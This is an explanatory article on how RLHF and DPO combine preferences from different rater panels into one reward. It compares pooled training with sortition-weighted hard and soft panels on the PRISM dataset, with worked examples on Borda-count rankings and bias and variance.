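# Combining preferences from different panels of raters into one reward signal: panel-specific and pooled training compared

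## What is a panel of raters, and how do its preferences train a model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for adjusting a language model using people's judgments of its answers. These people, called raters (or annotators in many papers), read two or more answers to the same prompt and mark which they prefer. A developer then trains the model to give answers more like the preferred ones. Raters often disagree, so the developer must decide whose judgments to use and how much each one counts. Pooled training uses all the comparisons in the dataset, without weighting them by rater. Panel-specific training either uses only the comparisons from a group chosen to represent a population, or uses everyone's comparisons and weights the raters so that the mix resembles such a group. Both approaches use the same mathematics to turn many individual choices into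 one score for each answer.

### From a comparison to a score

The training data consists of pairwise comparisons, each containing a prompt, two answers, and a record of which answer a rater preferred. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that comparisons are collected because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. A preference records only that the rater thought one answer was better than the other, so a comparison can be usable even if both answers are wrong.

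To get from choices to scores, developers usually start from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It supposes that each answer has a hidden strength, and that the chance of a rater preferring a to b is a's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. With each strength written as e raised to a score r, the formula becomes

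P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 1 gives 0.73, whether the scores are 1 and 0 or 101 and 100, because only the difference enters the formula.

Training runs the formula backwards, since the developer has the choices and wants the scores. The loss for each comparison, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

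loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the current scores are 2 for a and 1 for b, so the formula gives a 0.73 chance that a rater prefers a. If the next rater prefers a, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap a little. If the rater prefers b, the loss is 1.31 and training narrows the gap, with a push nearly three times as strong. If training used only these two answers, the gap would stop moving when the predicted probability equaled the share of raters who prefer a. If three in four raters prefer a, the gap stops moving when a scores about 1.1 higher than b.

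Raters can't compare every possible answer, so the developer trains a reward model to score answers that no rater has seen. A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. The developer fits it by minimizing the average loss over all the comparisons in the dataset. In the standard design, its inputs are the prompt and the answer, and don't include the rater's identity.

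### From the score to the language model

The developer next has the language model write answers, scores them with the reward model, and uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. This needs a brake. The reward model is accurate only on text resembling what it learned from, and a language model under unlimited pressure can drift away from such text or collapse into repeating a few high-scoring answers. The standard objective, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out, therefore has two parts:

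average reward − β × (drift from the starting model).

The drift term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets the penalty per unit of drift. To measure drift, the developer keeps a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model.

In theory, the trade-off has an exact solution, which multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(r/β) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. A 1-point lead in reward for answer a over answer b thus multiplies the odds of a over b by e^(1/β), which is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. The larger figure applies to a whole answer, and over a hundred words it comes to only about ten percent per word. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when the penalty is weak,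 a mistake in combining raters' preferences that looks minor in the reward model can greatly change what the finished model writes.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues took the exact solution above and solved it for the reward:

r(answer) = β × log(new model's probability of the answer / reference model's probability of it) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

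The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the last term cancels. What remains goes straight into the loss:

loss = −log sigmoid(β × log-ratio of the chosen answer − β × log-ratio of the rejected answer).

Both log-ratios come from probabilities that the two language models already compute, so the developer can train directly on the comparisons without fitting a reward model or sampling new answers during training.

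The score is still there, however, as an implicit reward equal to β times the log-ratio. It is high for answers that the new model makes much more likely than the reference model did. Rafailov and colleagues, whose paper is subtitled *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, proved that, under mild assumptions, this form can express every reward function that Bradley–Terry comparisons could tell apart. Lambert remarks that people often miss the implicit reward and think DPO trains the language model without one.

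The two routes differ in practice. Lambert mentions several reports in which reinforcement learning performed slightly better than DPO, and DPO often lowers the probability of both answers in a pair, the rejected one by more. These differences seem secondary for the question of whose preferences count, because both routes produce one score per answer to a given prompt, the same for every user. The phrase "one reward signal" covers both.

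### Pools, panels and quotas

The comparisons in a dataset come from particular people. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) distinguishes three groups. The target population is everyone whose values the training should reflect, such as all adults in the United States. The pool is all the raters whose preferences are in the dataset. A panel is a set of raters from the pool, chosen or weighted to represent the target population.

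Most pools are convenience samples, made up of whoever was easy to recruit. Outsiders can rarely check a pool's makeup. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis which found that the developers of major models virtually stopped reporting on their annotators' backgrounds or training after 2022. It is also unclear how much of the signal still comes from people. According to Lambert, AI models now produce most of the popular datasets for DPO, while the leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage and do not disclose the balance of human and AI data they use.

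Xu and colleagues compare building a preference dataset to running a survey, and they recommend doing what survey researchers do, which is to define the target population, recruit to quotas, and correct any remaining imbalances by weighting. A quota is a minimum and a maximum number of places for a category of people. If women make up half of the population and the tolerance is a tenth of the target, a panel of 100 needs between 45 and 55 women. Sana and colleagues set these bounds on one attribute at a time, so a panel can meet every quota and still leave out a combination of attributes. For example, a panel that is half women and half people over fifty could meet both quotas without including any women under fifty.

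A representative sample matches the population's composition, but only on certain characteristics. A sample can match the census on age and still be very unrepresentative on religion or politics, so the label means little unless the reader knows which characteristics were matched. These concerns belong to pluralistic alignment, which *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes as the effort to build AI systems that can represent diverse human values and perspectives.

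### The PRISM dataset

To compare panels, a researcher needs to know which rater made each choice and something about that rater. Public preference datasets rarely include both. The main exception is PRISM, which is the source of much of the evidence on panels. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*) built it from the judgments of 1,500 people born in 75 countries, whom they recruited in November and December 2023 through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants.

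Kirk and colleagues first surveyed each participant about their background and what they wanted from a language model. They then asked for six conversations: two on any topic, two on something tied to the participant's values, and two on something that people in the participant's community would argue over. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the position as a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. The top-scoring model then continued the conversation alone, giving two answers to rate at every turn. Kirk and colleagues gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good, because they wanted the participants' own judgments, including their disagreements. The resulting dataset has 8,011 conversations with 21 models and 68,371 scored answers, each linked through a pseudonymous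 ID to the rater's demographics and survey replies.

Scores convert easily into comparisons. Sana and colleagues took every pair of answers to the same message whose scores differed and recorded the higher-scoring answer as preferred. Four answers with four different scores yield six comparisons, and the whole dataset yielded 57,750 from 1,394 raters. Because each comparison uses scores that one rater gave in a single turn, it doesn't matter that one person's 80 may be another person's 60. The comparisons don't record how strongly a rater preferred an answer, so 71 against 70 counts the same as 95 against 5. Sana and colleagues concede that the small gaps may be noise.

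Prolific supplied UK and US samples meant to match the census only on age, ethnicity and gender. Kirk and colleagues still found some skew in these traits; the US sample had too many White and middle-aged people. They partly corrected the skew by keeping only as many people from each combination of age, ethnicity and gender as were needed to match the census, or everyone available where there were too few. This left 243 people in the UK sample and 230 in the US sample. The 230 form PRISM's representative United States sample, US-Rep.

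Rebalancing could not fully match the samples to the census. One census target was 0.83 of a Black woman aged 18 to 24, and there were no Asian women aged 45 to 54 to add. After rebalancing, some groups were still up to about seven percentage points away from their census share. White participants remained over-represented in the US sample, and the UK sample still had too few people over 65. Kirk and colleagues also note that trimming a sample to match the census traits more closely makes it smaller, and therefore a worse guide to traits that nobody matched, such as education, income and political affiliation.

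PRISM's sample as a whole leans White, Western and educated, and all its participants are English-speaking crowdworkers. Its 21 models date from 2023, and newer ones have long surpassed them. The scores are therefore better evidence about how raters differ than about how current systems perform.

### Why it matters who is on the panel

The choice of raters matters because raters often disagree. If they agreed, any handful of them would lead to roughly the same scores. Xu and colleagues report that over 30 percent of the examples in two public preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, contain disagreement. Pure annotation error accounts for fewer than a quarter of those cases.

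Changing the mix of raters can change which answer training favors, even if no rater changes their mind. Suppose 80 percent of one group prefer answer a to answer b, only 30 percent of a second group do, and each rater compares the two answers once. If the first group makes up 70 percent of the raters, 65 percent of the comparisons favor a, and a's fitted Bradley–Terry score is about 0.62 higher than b's. If the groups are equal in size, 55 percent of the comparisons favor a, and its lead falls to 0.20. If the first group makes up only 30 percent of the raters, 45 percent of the comparisons favor a, b leads by 0.20, and training pushes the language model toward b instead.

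Halpern and colleagues state that when raters really do disagree, fitting a reward model aggregates preferences as well as performing statistical estimation, and the loss contains a rule for settling conflicts. Any such rule can only use the comparisons it receives, so choosing or weighting the raters is part of choosing what the model learns. This is true even if a developer pools everyone without making a deliberate choice, because pooling gives each group a weight that depends on how many of its members happened to sign up and how many comparisons each of them gave.

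## How much does each person count under hard, soft, representative and pooled training?

Every scheme for combining raters' preferences gives each rater a share of the training loss, and the shares add up to one. Write L_i for the average loss over rater i's comparisons and v_i for that rater's share. Then

training loss = v_1 × L_1 + v_2 × L_2 + … + v_n × L_n,

and choosing a scheme means choosing the v's. Sana and colleagues trained models on PRISM under four schemes. Full PRISM, their name for pooled training, uses every comparison from every rater. US-Rep uses only the comparisons from PRISM's representative United States sample. The Hard Panel uses only the comparisons from 145 people, whom a lottery picks under quotas that match US adults. The Soft Panel uses everyone's comparisons but weights each person by their inclusion probability, which is the chance that the lottery would pick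 them. A later version of the paper, *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, keeps both panel schemes.

| Scheme | Raters | Comparisons | Share of rater i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PRISM | 1,394 | 57,750 | N_i / 57,750 |
| US-Rep | 230 | 9,541 | N_i / 9,541 |
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 1 / 145 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | π_i / 145 |

N_i is the number of comparisons rater i gave, and π_i is that rater's inclusion probability. Under US-Rep and the Hard Panel, everyone outside the chosen group has a share of zero.

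### Counting comparisons or counting people

Plain pooling averages the loss over comparisons, so raters who gave more comparisons count for more. Someone with 80 comparisons counts four times as much as someone with 20. This happens whenever each comparison is treated as one row of data, whether or not the developer intends it. For the Hard and Soft Panels, Sana and colleagues instead divide each rater's total loss by N_i, the number of comparisons that rater gave, which they describe as "one person, one voice". They mention no such division for Full PRISM or US-Rep.

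PRISM's design limits how much the number of comparisons can vary from person to person. Kirk and colleagues asked each person to hold six conversations of two to ten turns. Each conversation yields up to six comparisons from the opening message and at most one from each later turn, so a person could give up to 42 comparisons if all six conversations ended after two turns, and up to 90 if all six ran to ten. The average was 41. Some people held more or fewer than six conversations because they misunderstood the instructions, lost count or had technical trouble.

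Other datasets are far more lopsided. Kirk and colleagues report that 28 people supplied more than 80 percent of the feedback in an early dataset that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. Pooling this dataset with equal weight on each comparison mostly reproduces the preferences of those 28 people, however many others took part.

### How the lottery picks a panel

The lottery comes from sortition, the method used to choose the members of a citizens' assembly. Organizers invite thousands of people at random, and typically only 2 to 5 percent accept. These volunteers rarely match the population (college graduates, for example, tend to be over-represented), so the organizers draw the assembly from them by lot under demographic quotas. Sana and colleagues treat PRISM's raters as the volunteers and run the lottery with LEXIMIN, an algorithm from *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*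 (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021).

LEXIMIN starts from quotas, which Sana and colleagues set on seven attributes: ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. In each category, the panel's share must be within a tenth of the population's share. The answers "Other" and "Prefer not to say" have no quota. The largest panel that the pool could fill under these limits had 145 people.

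A feasible panel is a group of 145 raters that meets every quota. There are far too many feasible panels to list. Flanigan and colleagues proved that finding even one is computationally hard in the worst case, although optimization software solved each of their ten real cases in between a second and about an hour.

A lottery assigns a probability to each feasible panel. A rater's inclusion probability is the sum of the probabilities of the panels that contain them. LEXIMIN chooses a lottery that makes the lowest inclusion probability as high as possible. If several lotteries tie, it makes the second-lowest as high as possible, then the third-lowest, and so on.

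Flanigan and colleagues illustrate this with five volunteers and a panel of three. Alice and Ciara are young women, Dan is a young man, Ella is an old woman and Bob is an old man. The quotas require two young people, one old person, and at least one person of each gender. Five panels qualify:

- Alice, Bob and Ciara
- Alice, Bob and Dan
- Ciara, Bob and Dan
- Alice, Dan and Ella
- Ciara, Dan and Ella

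Each panel contains exactly one of Bob and Ella, so their inclusion probabilities add up to 1. The lower of the two can't exceed 1/2, and LEXIMIN gives each 1/2. The other two places always go to two of Alice, Ciara and Dan, so their probabilities add up to 2, and the lowest of the three is as high as possible when each is 2/3. A lottery that picks the five panels, in the order above, with probabilities of 1/3, 1/12, 1/12, 1/4 and 1/4 achieves all of these values. An older algorithm called LEGACY, which fills the places one at a time, gives Ella only a 1/3 chance.

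In real assemblies the difference can be much larger. Flanigan and colleagues compared the two algorithms on data from ten assemblies, and in nine of them LEGACY left some volunteers with almost no chance of being selected. One British assembly had 1,727 volunteers for 110 places, an average chance of 6.4 percent. The unluckiest volunteer had at most a 0.03 percent chance under LEGACY, and 2.6 percent under LEXIMIN.

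LEXIMIN also gives equal chances to people with equal attributes. Suppose a lottery gave Alice a higher chance than Ciara, who has the same attributes. Swapping the two in every panel would give another valid lottery, because they count toward the same quotas. Tossing a coin to decide which of the two lotteries to run would give both women the average of their original chances. That would raise the lower chance and leave everyone else's chances unchanged, so LEXIMIN would not have chosen the original lottery.

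Raters have unequal chances of selection only because of the quotas. Without quotas, LEXIMIN would give each of the n raters the same probability, k/n for a panel of k, and the Soft Panel would be the same as pooling by person.

### The hard and soft losses

Sana and colleagues first average the loss within each rater:

L_i = (1/N_i) × (sum of the losses on rater i's comparisons).

For the Hard Panel, they draw one panel S of k people and average over its members:

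hard loss(S) = (1/k) × (sum of L_i over the raters in S).

For the Soft Panel, they keep everyone and weight by inclusion probability:

soft loss = (sum of π_i × L_i over all raters) / (sum of π_i over all raters).

The soft loss equals the hard loss averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw. The proof takes three steps:

1. Rater i adds L_i/k to the hard loss when the panel includes them, and nothing otherwise. The panel includes them with probability π_i, so on average they add π_i × L_i/k.
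2. Adding this up over all raters, the average hard loss is (1/k) × (sum of π_i × L_i).
3. Every panel has exactly k members, so the inclusion probabilities add up to k. Replacing k with the sum of the π_i gives the soft loss.

This holds for any fixed model and for any loss that the developer computes one comparison at a time, including the DPO loss. Training on one hard panel can still produce a different model from soft training, since a single panel can be far from the average. Sana and colleagues got different results from the two methods.

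Their code also departs slightly from the soft loss formula. It divides the weighted loss of each small batch of comparisons by the total weight in that batch, which keeps the training steps comparable in size to those of ordinary DPO. But this also means that a comparison from a given rater counts for more in a batch where the other weights are low.

### A pool of ten raters

A small example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose a pool contains eight raters from group A and two from group B, who compare an answer y with an alternative. Each A rater makes 50 comparisons and prefers y in 60 percent of them. Each B rater makes 20 and prefers y in 20 percent. The target population is half A and half B, and the panel has four places, so the quotas require two people from each group.

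Both B raters must be on every panel, so their inclusion probability is 1. The eight A raters have the same attributes and share the other two places, so each has an inclusion probability of 2/8, or 0.25. The table also includes a fixed subset with two raters from each group, counted by comparison, as a small stand-in for US-Rep.

| Scheme | Share of each A rater | Share of each B rater | Support for y | Fitted lead of y |
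|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, by comparison | 11.4% | 4.5% | 56.4% | +0.26 |
| Pooled, by person | 10% | 10% | 52% | +0.08 |
| Fixed subset, by comparison | 35.7% (two raters) | 14.3% | 48.6% | −0.06 |
| Hard Panel, any draw | 25% (two raters) | 25% | 40% | −0.41 |
| Soft Panel | 6.25% | 25% | 40% | −0.41 |

Of the 440 comparisons, 240 from group A and 8 from group B favor y, so pooling by comparison gives y about 56 percent support. Counting by person gives (8 × 60 + 2 × 20)/10 = 52 percent. The soft weights give each group a total weight of 2, so support is the average of 60 and 20 percent, or 40 percent. Pooled training therefore favors y and soft training favors the alternative, even though both use the same 440 comparisons.

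The last column is the Bradley–Terry score of y minus that of the alternative. Training can magnify these small differences. With Sana and colleagues' drift penalty of β = 0.1, the exact solution for the pooled loss multiplies the odds of y over the alternative by about 13, while the solution for the soft loss divides them by about 58.

The first and last rows differ in two ways. Counting people instead of comparisons lowers support for y from 56.4 to 52 percent, and weighting by inclusion probability lowers it further to 40 percent. Sana and colleagues did not train a model on the whole pool with equal weight per person, so the difference between their Soft Panel and Full PRISM models combines both changes. The first change is probably small in PRISM, because the number of comparisons per person is fairly even.

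Choosing the right people for the fixed subset doesn't guarantee that each group gets the right share of the weight. Half of the subset's members belong to group B, but they supply only 40 of its 140 comparisons, so group B gets 29 percent of the weight.

### The luck of one draw

So far every hard panel has given the same answer, because all the A raters had the same preferences. Now suppose that four of them prefer y every time and the other four only 20 percent of the time. Group A still supports y at 60 percent overall, and the Soft Panel still gives 40. But the result of a hard panel now depends on which two A raters the lottery picks:

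- In 6 of the 28 possible pairs, both always prefer y. The panel's support for y is 60 percent.
- In 16 pairs, one of each kind is on the panel, and support is 40 percent.
- In 6 pairs, both usually reject y, and support is 20 percent.

If all pairs are equally likely, about 21 percent of hard panels favor y, although the average over draws is 40 percent. A developer who trains on one panel cannot tell from that panel alone whether the draw was unusual.

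The 21 percent figure depends on how the lottery groups people into panels, and the inclusion probabilities don't determine that. In a lottery over four panels, each with a probability of 1/4 and a different pair of A raters, every A rater still has an inclusion probability of 0.25. No panel favors y if each pair has one supporter of y and one opponent, but half the panels do if supporters are always paired with each other.

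The usual way of computing LEXIMIN builds the lottery from only a few panels, which can produce extreme correlations in who serves together (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026, *Maximally Random Sortition*). This method starts with a handful of feasible panels, finds the fairest lottery over them, and adds another panel only if that would make the result fairer. Flanigan and colleagues proved that a pool of n people never needs more than n + 1 panels. Using so few panels keeps the computation manageable but leaves out nearly all the other feasible ones. De Azevedo and Gölz propose choosing the most random lottery that has the same inclusion probabilities. In the ten-rater example, that would make all 28 pairs equally likely.

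The soft loss depends only on the inclusion probabilities, so it is the same for all these lotteries. It removes the randomness from drawing a panel, but not the randomness in who joined the pool.

### Lower bias, higher variance

Soft weights make the result depend heavily on a few people. In the ten-rater example, each B rater has a quarter of the total weight. If one of them had preferred y 80 percent of the time instead of 20, soft support for y would have risen 15 percentage points, from 40 to 55 percent, and the learned preference would have flipped again. The same change would move support by 6 points if every person counted equally, and by less than 3 if every comparison did.

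Survey statisticians measure this dependence with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted people who would give an equally stable average:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The soft weights add up to 4, and their squares add up to 8 × 0.0625 + 2 × 1 = 2.5, so the effective sample size is 4²/2.5 = 6.4. The average across the ten raters is therefore about as stable as an average across 6.4 equally weighted raters, assuming individual preferences vary equally in both groups. A hard panel has an effective sample size of 4.

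Bias is the gap between what a scheme gives on average and what the target population prefers. Suppose the population is half group A, which supports y at 60 percent, and half group B, which supports it at 20 percent, so the right answer is 40 percent. If 80 percent of the raters come from group A, pooling by person gives 52 percent on average, which is 12 points too high, and recruiting more raters in the same proportions won't help. The Hard and Soft Panels avoid this bias, but their results have more variance, meaning that they change more with who happens to be included.

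Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much the groups disagree and how many raters there are. Suppose individuals' support for y varies around their group's average with a standard deviation of 30 points. The table shows the typical total error in points, combining bias and variance, for three cases. In the second and third cases, group B supports y at 50 percent, so the right answer is 55 percent and pooling by person gives an estimate only 3 points too high.

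| Case | Pooled, by person | Soft Panel | Hard Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 raters, B supports y at 20% | 15.3 | 11.9 | 15.0 |
| 10 raters, B supports y at 50% | 9.9 | 11.9 | 15.0 |
| 100 raters, B supports y at 50% | 4.2 | 3.8 | 4.7 |

Even with ten raters, the Soft Panel is the most accurate when the groups disagree strongly. Weighting so few raters reduces accuracy overall if the disagreement is small. With 100 raters in the same proportions and a panel of 40, the Soft Panel is again the most accurate, because a larger pool reduces variance but not bias.

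Kirk and colleagues found a similar problem with small samples in real data. They drew groups of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people from PRISM's representative samples, let each group choose its favorite language model, and measured how well that model suited the wider population. Smaller groups more often chose a model that suited the population less well.

Sana and colleagues don't report the effective sample size of PRISM's Soft Panel, but under the formula it must lie between 145, the size of the Hard Panel, and 1,394, the size of the pool. The inclusion probabilities add up to 145, and because none exceeds 1, their squares add up to at most 145. The effective sample size is therefore at least 145²/145 = 145. By this measure, soft weights are never less stable than a hard panel drawn from the same lottery. The Soft Panel also keeps the roughly 52,000 comparisons that the Hard Panel discards.

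PRISM's place in this range depends on how concentrated the inclusion probabilities are. LEXIMIN does nothing to prevent concentration because it raises low probabilities without regard for high ones, as Baharav and Flanigan (2024) explain in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*. When De Azevedo and Gölz ran it on 47 real assemblies, the highest inclusion probability averaged 97.5 percent. The average inclusion probability in PRISM is 10.4 percent, so a rater who was certain of a place would have almost ten times the average weight. Sana and colleagues mention capping the largest weights as a remedy. A cap reduces variance, but it also takes weight from the scarce groups that the quotas are meant to protect.

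### What the quotas leave uncontrolled

Quotas on single attributes don't control combinations of them. Flanigan and colleagues measured the resulting errors for the British assembly with 1,727 volunteers, comparing each two-attribute combination's expected share of the panel with its share of the population in a national survey. Most combinations came out close, but some were off by more than 15 percentage points. The panel shares were much closer to the product of the two quotas, which is what they would be if the attributes were unrelated. If older people in the population are less likely to have a degree, for example, a panel can meet its quotas on age and education and still contain too many older graduates. These results come from only one assembly, but single-attribute quotas wouldn't prevent the same errors in others.

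Adding a quota for every combination isn't practical, because seven attributes with four categories each would make 16,384 combinations for a panel of 145. Flanigan and colleagues suggest adding quotas for a few important combinations, or changing the algorithm's objective so that it also penalizes errors in those combinations' expected shares. Both approaches require knowing how common each combination is in the population.

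Panels can also be unrepresentative on attributes that have no quotas. De Azevedo and Gölz removed the quotas on one attribute at a time and checked how often the resulting panels still met them. In many cases, none of the few panels that the usual version of LEXIMIN could draw did. A more random lottery with the same inclusion probabilities did better.

Sana and colleagues matched the Hard Panel to US adults on seven attributes, but they set no quota for country and drew the panel from PRISM's raters worldwide. Of its 145 members, 56 came from PRISM's US study and 27 from its UK study. A married British Christian can therefore count toward the quotas for married people and Christians in the United States, even where British and American Christians disagree. US-Rep's members all come from the US sample, but Kirk and colleagues matched them only on age, ethnicity and gender.

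Quotas also don't control opinions within a group. In the ten-rater example, the A raters who always prefer y have the same attributes as those who usually reject it, so LEXIMIN gives them the same chance of selection, and a hard panel can easily include only one kind. Sana and colleagues acknowledge that quotas are "imperfect proxies for values". Soft weighting includes both kinds of A rater, but only in the proportions that joined the pool. If people who dislike chatbots rarely sign up to rate them, they will be scarce in every demographic group, and giving a group more weight won't add the opinions of people who never joined.

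## What does a single reward do when raters disagree?

Choosing or weighting raters settles how much each person's votes count. The training loss settles how the votes become a ranking of answers, and Sana and colleagues used the same basic loss, that of DPO, under all four schemes. Take two answers to one prompt, a and b, and let P be the weighted share of raters who prefer a. The average loss on this pair is

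loss = −P × log sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)) − (1 − P) × log sigmoid(r(b) − r(a)).

Raters affect the formula only through P. Hard, soft, representative and pooled training use different values of P, and may give some pairs more weight than others, but the formula stays the same. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) therefore treats RLHF as a form of voting, with the loss function defining the voting rule. The rule hardly matters when there are only two answers, because the one with more votes always scores higher, but with three or more, different rules can produce different winners from the same votes.

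### Training on all the votes ranks answers by Borda count

The Borda count is a voting rule that scores an option by how often, on average, raters prefer it to the other options. Bradley–Terry training produces the same ranking as the Borda count if raters compare every pair of answers equally often, there is plenty of data, and the reward model can give each answer any score.

The proof is short. Write P(a, y) for the share of raters who prefer a to y. At the best-fitting scores, a small change in r(a) cannot reduce the loss, so the derivative of the loss with respect to r(a) is zero. Working out that derivative gives

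sum of P(a, y) = sum of sigmoid(r(a) − r(y)), over all the other answers y.

The left side is a's Borda score, and the right side is the fitted model's predicted total. Adding 1/2 to both sides, as if a had also tied with itself, turns the right side into f(r(a)), where f(t) is the sum of sigmoid(t − r(y)) over every answer y, including a. Because f is the same for every answer and always increases with t, a higher Borda score means a higher reward.

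Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Zermelo and the ranking result, in nearly its present form, to Anderson and colleagues in 2009. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) restated the ranking result for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They call a rater's identity "hidden context" because it influences the rater's choices but is missing from the reward model's input.

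*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO's implicit reward also ranks answers by Borda score. DPO therefore raises the probability of the answer with the best Borda score by the largest factor relative to the reference model, but that answer can remain unlikely if the reference model almost never wrote it.

### Taking majorities first changes the rule

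When several raters judge the same pair, developers often keep only the majority's choice. Every P then becomes 1 or 0, and an answer's Borda score becomes the number of other answers it beats. Ranking answers by this number is the Copeland rule. Halpern and colleagues point out that many prominent systems use majority labels and treat the minority's votes as noise.

Suppose a share p of raters rank three answers, from best to worst, as a, b, c, and the rest rank them b, c, a. Answer a wins a share p of its comparisons with each of the other two, so its Borda score is 2p. Answer b wins a share 1 − p of its comparisons with a and all of its comparisons with c, so it scores 2 − p. Answer c scores 1 − p. Pooled training puts a ahead of b only when 2p is greater than 2 − p, so p must exceed two thirds. With majority labels, a beats both b and c when p exceeds one half.

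| Share ranking a first | Borda score of a | Borda score of b | Borda score of c | Winner, all votes | Winner, majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.90 | 1.55 | 0.55 | b | b |
| 60% | 1.20 | 1.40 | 0.40 | b | a |
| 70% | 1.40 | 1.30 | 0.30 | a | a |

If one panel contains 60 percent a-supporters and another contains 70 percent, training on all the votes gives them different winners, while majority labels give them the same one. That ten-point difference is modest compared with the ten-rater example in the previous section, where soft weighting raised group B's share of the weight from 20 to 50 percent. However, moving from 45 to 55 percent a-supporters would change the winner under majority labels but not the winner from training on all the votes.

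When a wins 60 percent of its direct comparisons with b, the fitted Bradley–Terry scores put b about 0.30 ahead, which implies that a would win only 42 percent. One score per answer can't match all the win shares at once, and b's score is higher because it wins every comparison with c. With a drift penalty of β = 0.1, the exact solution multiplies the odds of b over a by about 21. When a wins 70 percent, it leads by 0.16, which multiplies its odds over b by about 5.

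It isn't obvious whether *a* or *b* should win at 60 percent. A majority prefers *a* to every alternative, but 40 percent of raters rank *a* last, and nobody ranks *b* last.

Real datasets fit this description only loosely. In PRISM, each person rated answers in their own conversations, so there are no majorities to take. If exactly one rater labels each pair, P is 1 or 0, and training on all the votes is the same as training on majority labels. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects pairwise majorities in this case, but each majority is one person's vote. Raters' preferences then mix only because the reward model generalizes across similar prompts and answers. The Borda result is a good guide to the direction in which pooling shifts scores, though it won't predict every one.

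### Other answers and other raters can change the winner

If c were not in the dataset, a would win under both rules at 60 percent. Including c makes b the pooled winner, even though every rater thinks c is worse than b. More copies of c strengthen the effect. With k near-identical versions of c, pooled training ranks a first only if p exceeds (k + 1)/(k + 2), which is two thirds for one version, three quarters for two, and ten elevenths for nine. Language models often produce many paraphrases of one answer, so the number of copies may reflect how the developer sampled answers rather than raters' preferences. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbors, but it requires a way to measure how similar answers are.

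Shirali and colleagues checked how often this kind of sensitivity could arise with real opinions, using rewards estimated from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking in 306 questions and the top option in 136. For half of the 306, shifting less than 23 percent of the sampling weight was enough to change the ranking. Two teams using the same panel could therefore train toward different answers if they sampled the options differently.

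Raters can also gain by misreporting. If the 60 percent who support a all pretend to rank b last, b's Borda score falls from 1.4 to 0.8, and a wins with 1.2. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this incentive exists whenever a developer combines many people's comparisons this way.

Adding a rater can make that rater's favorite answer less likely, even when the rater ranks honestly. Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, studied OpenAI's CoVal dataset, in which an average of about 17 people rank four answers to each prompt. In one case, adding a rater who ranked an answer first cut its probability under DPO from 87 to 27 percent. This can happen because the new rater also ranks the other answers, which can raise another answer's score by more than the favorite's. A small β and a lopsided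 reference model then magnify the difference.

Such reversals occur only under unusual conditions. Depending on the settings, 13 to 332 of the 1,399 CoVal prompts were sensitive to a single rater. Of those, 14 to 20 percent showed such a reversal at β = 0.1, counting cases where a rater who ranked an answer last raised its probability. When Holliday and colleagues trained real models with DPO, nearly all the predicted reversals appeared.

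### Comparisons hide how much people care

Suppose 90 percent of raters prefer answer y to an alternative by 0.5 units of utility, meaning the value they place on an answer, and the other 10 percent prefer the alternative by 5 units. If each rater chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula with their own utilities, y wins

0.9 × sigmoid(0.5) + 0.1 × sigmoid(−5) = 0.9 × 0.622 + 0.1 × 0.007 = 56 percent

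of the comparisons. Its average utility is nevertheless lower than the alternative's, because 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 5 = −0.05. The sigmoid flattens strong preferences. A preference of 5 units is ten times as strong as one of 0.5, but it moves the choice probability only about four times as far from one half.

A population in which everyone prefers y by about 0.24 would also choose y 56 percent of the time, and in that population y does have the higher average utility. Anonymous comparisons look the same in both populations. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably learn the ranking by average utility without some information about who made which comparison.

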